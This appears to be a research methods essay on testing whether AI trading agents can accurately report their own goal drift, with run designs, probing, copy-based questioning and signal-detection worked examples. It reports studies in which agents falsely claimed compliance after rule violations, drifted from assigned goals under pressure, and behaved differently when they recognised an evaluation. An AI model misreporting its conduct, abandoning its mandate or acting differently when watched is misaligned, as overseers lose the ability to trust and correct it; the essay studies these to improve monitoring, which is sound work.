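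Researchers should fix the rule before collecting the main data. Zhang and colleagues set every threshold on 100 questions and tested their agents on 300 others. A drift researcher could likewise settle the rule on a small set of runs and apply it unchanged to new ones. A null test like Kaplan's, on runs without pressure, would show how often ordinary variation crosses the threshold.

### Which runs to include

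A test needs runs in which "I have drifted" is the right report and runs in which it is wrong.

| Kind of run | How the researcher produces it | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural drift | Long runs without persuasive messages or inserted text | Drift |
| Induced drift | Persuasive messages, or a takeover from an agent that drifted | Drift, if the agent's own trades are off task |
| Sham trial | Neutral messages, or a takeover from an agent that stayed on task | No drift |
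| Authorised change | Someone with authority changes the goal | No drift |

Researchers have produced most of these runs, but nobody seems to have compared a model's reports across all four. In takeover runs, the question should be about the agent's current trades, because the agent did not make the earlier ones.

Natural drift will be the hardest to collect. Newer models barely drifted in 30 quarters of trading, even under pressure. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that recent models resist a single push but become vulnerable when the pressure continues and their instructions leave out the relevant specification. Researchers could look for more cases in such runs, which are closer to ordinary use, though the pressure means they aren't fully natural. The missing specification also makes it harder to say what counts as drift, so two people should label these runs before seeing any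 self-reports, and the researcher should separately analyse the cases on which they disagree.

A well-controlled test includes authorised goal changes to check whether an agent can tell drift from a new assignment. Menon and colleagues found that models differ widely in which instruction they follow when the source of authority is unclear. They gave agents one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message immediately after. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning rarely did.

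To avoid this ambiguity, the system prompt could name the fund's manager as the only person who may change the goal. Halfway through each run, either the manager or a shareholder would send the agent the same message telling it to pursue profit, with each sending it in half the runs. An agent that then starts buying oil shares makes similar trades in both cases, but it has drifted only if it obeyed the shareholder. If it reports drift whenever its trades change, it will give false alarms after the manager's message.

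### Three groups

The researcher would randomly assign runs to three groups, using the same stocks and messages in each:

- Agents in the first group receive no instruction about drift, so any report is one they volunteer.
- Agents in the second group receive an instruction to say so whenever they notice that they have left their assigned goal.
- Agents in the third group receive thought probes at random quarters.

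A judge who doesn't know which runs drifted should read the volunteered reports. The judge can distinguish "I have departed from my mandate" from "I should check that I haven't departed from my mandate", which a keyword search might confuse.

The instruction in the second group may affect the agents' drift as well as their reports. In a separate comparison by Mehta, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and the share of hints followed rose from 29.5% to 53.2% when the model was told to look for hints. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain some of these differences. But if an instruction to watch for something can make a model more susceptible to it, the three groups may drift at different rates, and a researcher has to compare those rates before comparing the reports.

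### Questioning a copy

A researcher testing a model can save the text of a run and the state of the simulation at a random moment, start a copy from that point, question the copy and discard it. The original run continues undisturbed, which a psychologist can't arrange with a human participant.

*Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a related tool that pauses simulations with several agents at set points so that researchers can query an agent's beliefs, replay an encounter or change what the agent sees. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), an agent answered several factual questions about the same moment in its run, such as whether its last action had succeeded, each without the other questions or answers in its input. In a drift test, one copy of the agent could say which goal its trades serve, a second could quote its instructions and a third could rate its confidence.

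Each copy needs everything the original could use, including the original's chain of thought. The copy's tools must act only on the copied simulation, or a copy that decides to correct itself could sell the original's shares.

Comparing copies with agents in the interrupted group would measure reactivity, the change that measurement causes. Their first answers should differ only by chance, because an agent that has not yet been questioned is in the same position as a copy. The differences would appear afterwards, in the agent's trades and later answers. Suppose 80 of 200 uninterrupted runs drift (40%), but only 50 of 200 interrupted runs do (25%). The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24, so the questions probably reduced drift.

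A more precise test would continue two copies of a model from the same point, but have only one answer a question first. Because the copies share the same history up to that point, any consistent difference across many such pairs must come from the question and answer. This test has so far only been proposed for drift.

Earlier answers may also affect later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed "Yes" or "No" in a model's turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked it a different question about chess. Across 22 open models, the first answer shifted the second, but the direction depended on the pair of questions. An agent that denies drift in quarter 10 might therefore be more likely to deny it in quarter 20, whatever it has done in between.

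Armstrong did not repeat the same question or ask about a model's own conduct, so the effect on drift reports could be larger or smaller. A researcher could measure it with the same method by inserting an earlier "yes" into one copy and an earlier "no" into another, then asking both about their current trades.

Interrupting people with questions about their attention doesn't always change how often they volunteer reports of mind wandering. Kane and colleagues describe a study by Varao-Sousa and Kingstone in which students reported their own mind wandering during three lectures, only one of which included thought probes. The students volunteered reports about equally often in all three. The equivalent check for models is whether probed agents volunteer more reports between probes than agents in the uninterrupted group.

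Copying protects the original run, but the question still affects the copy. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), a larger version of their study of self-ratings, tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each model's internal state after a rating question with its state after the user's ordinary next message. The rating question shifted the internal measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

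The ratings followed the model's internal state after the question more closely than its state before the question. Where the ratings and the internal measure were reliably related, the measure explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when taken after the question and only 2.0% when taken before it. This weakens the case, based mainly on one small Llama model, that such ratings describe the reply the model has just written.

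A copy that says "yes, I have drifted" may therefore have made the comparison only because someone asked. A person's "yes" to a thought probe has the same problem. The answer can show that the agent was able to recognise its drift when asked, but only a volunteered report or evidence from a model's activations could suggest that it had noticed before being asked.

### When and how to ask

The human studies suggest several precautions. Since more frequent probes may reduce reported mind wandering, the researcher should vary the number of questions in the interrupted group, perhaps using one, three or six per run. The main question should be "Which goal do your latest trades serve?", which asks what the agent is doing rather than why. The answers should include both goals and "neither", in random order.

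If the researcher also uses yes-or-no questions, "yes" should mean drift in half of them and staying on task in the other half. A few unrelated questions with known answers would reveal any general tendency to agree. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) adds yes-or-no questions to the histories of agents in simulated environments and subtracts an estimate of the bias that the question induces. But that bias may change during a run, so unrelated questions would still be useful.

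Drift usually becomes more likely as a run goes on, so an agent that says "yes" late in every run could seem to notice it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar flaw in their original measure of whether agents stopped searching in response to useless results. A simulated agent that ignored the results and stopped based on how long it had been running scored +0.5, as if it were responding to the evidence. They fixed this by comparing decisions made at the same step. A drift test should likewise match each question in a drifted run with one in the same quarter of an on-task run.

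An agent might also infer drift from poor results, as people infer mind wandering from their mistakes. To detect this, the researcher should include agents that keep to low-emission stocks while the fund loses money, and agents that drift from them while it makes money. If agents report drift when the fund loses money, rather than when their trades move away from low-emission stocks, they are basing their reports on the fund's results.

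### Does the agent recognise the test?

Models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise one. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence that told models the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias and led them to mention the evaluation more often. In a drift test, knowing that it is being evaluated could make an agent stick more closely to its goal or admit more readily to leaving it.

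*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment for a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Repeated thought probes make a test easier to recognise, because fund managers rarely keep asking a trader which goal the latest trades serve. Putting each question to a separate copy of the run keeps the questions out of the original, but each copy still sees one. The researcher could ask another copy whether the run looks like a test, then compare drift and reports between runs it identifies as tests and runs it doesn't. Adding an explicit evaluation notice to some runs would be a stronger test of whether recognition affects the results, because the researcher would control which runs received it.

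Kaplan made a simpler check and found that behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests, although this did not rule out an effect. Measures of recognition have their own biases. Li and colleagues found that a question chosen because it worked well on one model could perform near chance on others. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in their measurements depended on which model had written the ordinary transcripts used for comparison.

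### A worked example

Suppose the researcher questions one copy of the agent near the end of each of the 200 uninterrupted runs. At that point, 80 agents have drifted and 120 are on task. A text-only observer reads the same text and answers the same question about the agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | "Yes" in 80 drifted runs | "Yes" in 120 on-task runs | H | F | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
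| The agent's copy | 48 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 |
| Text-only observer | 44 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.16 |

The agent's d-prime is z(0.60) − z(0.15) = 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29. Its uncertainty depends on the number of runs of each kind:

standard error² = H(1 − H) ÷ (80 × h₁²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (120 × h₂²)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F), about 0.386 and 0.233. The two terms come to 0.0201 and 0.0195, so the standard error is about 0.20 and the 95% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.68. This interval is well above zero, so the agent's answers clearly contain information about its drift.

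These results don't show that the agent has any special access to its own state. The observer's d-prime is only 0.13 lower than the agent's, because it caught four fewer drifted runs. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.28 and a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.68, which includes both no advantage and quite a large one. An 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.13 would require about 7,600 runs.

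Comparing the answers run by run is usually more precise, because the agent and the observer tend to get the same cases right. Suppose both catch 36 of the drifted runs, the agent alone catches 12, and the observer alone catches 8. If they were equally good at detecting drift, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur by chance about half the time.

The same comparison shows how much the self-report adds for a supervisor. If a "yes" from either the self-report or the observer counts as an alarm, the two together catch 56 of the 80 drifted runs. Each raises 18 false alarms. If 10 of these overlap, they raise 26 in total. Adding the self-report to the observer then produces 12 more correct alarms and 8 more false ones, and increases d-prime from 1.16 to about 1.31.

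The test also needs a strong observer to compare the agent against. Ferrara proposes taking the best result from three observers: another copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on visible text. Ferrara ran only the first, so even if the agent beat it, a better observer might still match the agent.

These standard errors are valid only if the runs are independent. If many takeover runs begin from the same transcript, as in Menon and colleagues' pressure experiment, 200 runs provide less information than 200 independent runs would. Kaplan dealt with a similar problem by treating all paraphrases of a question as one unit, and a drift researcher could do the same with all runs that share a transcript.

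If the agent had scored near zero, the researcher would have needed to check that the test could detect accurate reports by running it on a copy trained to report drift, as Ferrara did for altered activations. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance could then show whether the agent's reports were useless or the experiment was too imprecise to tell.

### False alarms when drift is rare

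In the experiment, 48 of the agent's 66 alarms were correct, or about 73%. But the researcher chose conditions that made 40% of runs drift. If only 5% of runs drift in ordinary use, a much larger share of the agent's alarms would be false.

In 1,000 such runs, 50 agents would drift and 950 would stay on task. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the agents would report 30 of the drifted runs, miss the other 20, and raise about 143 false alarms. Only 30 of the roughly 173 alarms, or about 17%, would be true.

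A stricter threshold would make each alarm more likely to be true but miss more drift. With a d-prime of 1.29 and the usual bell-curve assumptions, half the alarms would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.55%, which would lower the hit rate to about 10%. Self-reports this accurate might be useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but a system that shut down an agent after every alarm would usually stop one that was on task.

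### Delay, content, confidence and correction

A late report can still count as a hit, so delay needs its own score. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used a model to read complete runs and find the step where an agent took a wrong direction, the failure that ended it, and the step where the agent chose a direction that worked. A drift researcher could use the same method to mark the first off-task trade, the report, and the return to the assigned goal. If the agent makes its first off-task trade in quarter 12 and reports it in quarter 17, the delay is five quarters.

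Average delay can be misleading because it leaves out drift that the agent never reports. An agent that reports two of ten drifts after one quarter and misses the other eight has an average delay of one quarter. The share of drifts reported within one, three and five quarters is more informative. The researcher should calculate the same shares for on-task runs, since repeated questions create more chances for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 15% per question, ten independent questions would produce at least one false "yes" in about 80% of on-task runs.

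The content of a report matters because an agent can describe its conduct without admitting that anything is wrong. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classifies the final reports of ten models after 172 rule violations. Sixty reports falsely claimed compliance, 48 described the action without calling it a violation, and 2 left it out. The other 62 disclosed the violation, 41 of them with a justification. The share of honest reports is 64% if any accurate description counts, but 36% if the report must admit the violation. For drift, the strict standard should require the agent to name its assigned goal and explain how its trades depart from it.

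The researcher can score confidence with AUROC, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the percentages themselves are accurate, which depends on how common drift is. Suppose 70% of the runs given a particular rating in the experiment have drifted. If only 5% of runs drift in ordinary use, and the agent uses the rating in the same way, about 16% of the runs with that rating will have drifted.

A test needs to score correction separately because agents often fail to act on their own judgments. The seven agents that Zhang and colleagues tested almost always recognised useless search results, but five of them stopped searching after five such results on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of the 284 questions on which this happened, yet it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer. Three smaller models still failed to stop in response to the evidence when the researchers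 added each model's own running count of useless results to the conversation.

For drift, correction means the score returns below 0.2 and stays there. The researcher should compare agents that report drift with drifting agents that don't, since some may return to their task without reporting the drift. Only reports made during the original run count in this comparison, because the copy's reports never reach the original.

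### Where the analogy with mind wandering fails

When a person's mind wanders, their work on the task may show little sign of it, so nobody else can report it as well as they can. This test measures an agent's drift by its trades, so an outside reader who sees those trades may be able to identify the drift as well as the agent can.

Participants in the human studies have agreed to report every lapse they notice, but agents in the first group have no such instruction. They may notice drift and have no reason to mention it, so their silence doesn't show that they missed it. The second group matches the human method more closely.

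A reader who reports drift by pressing a key doesn't change the book, but an agent's report becomes part of the text it continues from, so volunteering one may affect what the agent does next. And while people may forget a thought within seconds, an agent in quarter 30 can reread what it did in quarter 12. If it then correctly reports that it drifted in quarter 12, it may have discovered the drift only on rereading.

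Two hundred runs of one model are more like one person tested 200 times than like 200 people. They can give a precise result for that version of the model but provide little evidence about others. Testing several versions from the same developer would help less than testing unrelated models, because related models share much of their training.

Some parts of the analogy hold up better. *Recognizing Mind Wandering* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) simulates a person meditating on the breath. In the simulation, the person could begin to recognize a lapse while the distraction still dominated, and their attention could return to the breath without any recognition. An agent can likewise notice drift before correcting it, or correct it without noticing. But the researchers specified the cycle that the simulation followed, so it can't show how often this happens in people, let alone in language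 models.

Singh and colleagues point out that psychologists have to infer the mechanism behind a person's self-report from carefully designed behavioural tests, whereas researchers can observe every internal computation of a language model. If an agent's reports did beat the best outside reader, researchers with access to its weights could look for the computation responsible and test whether removing it eliminated the advantage.
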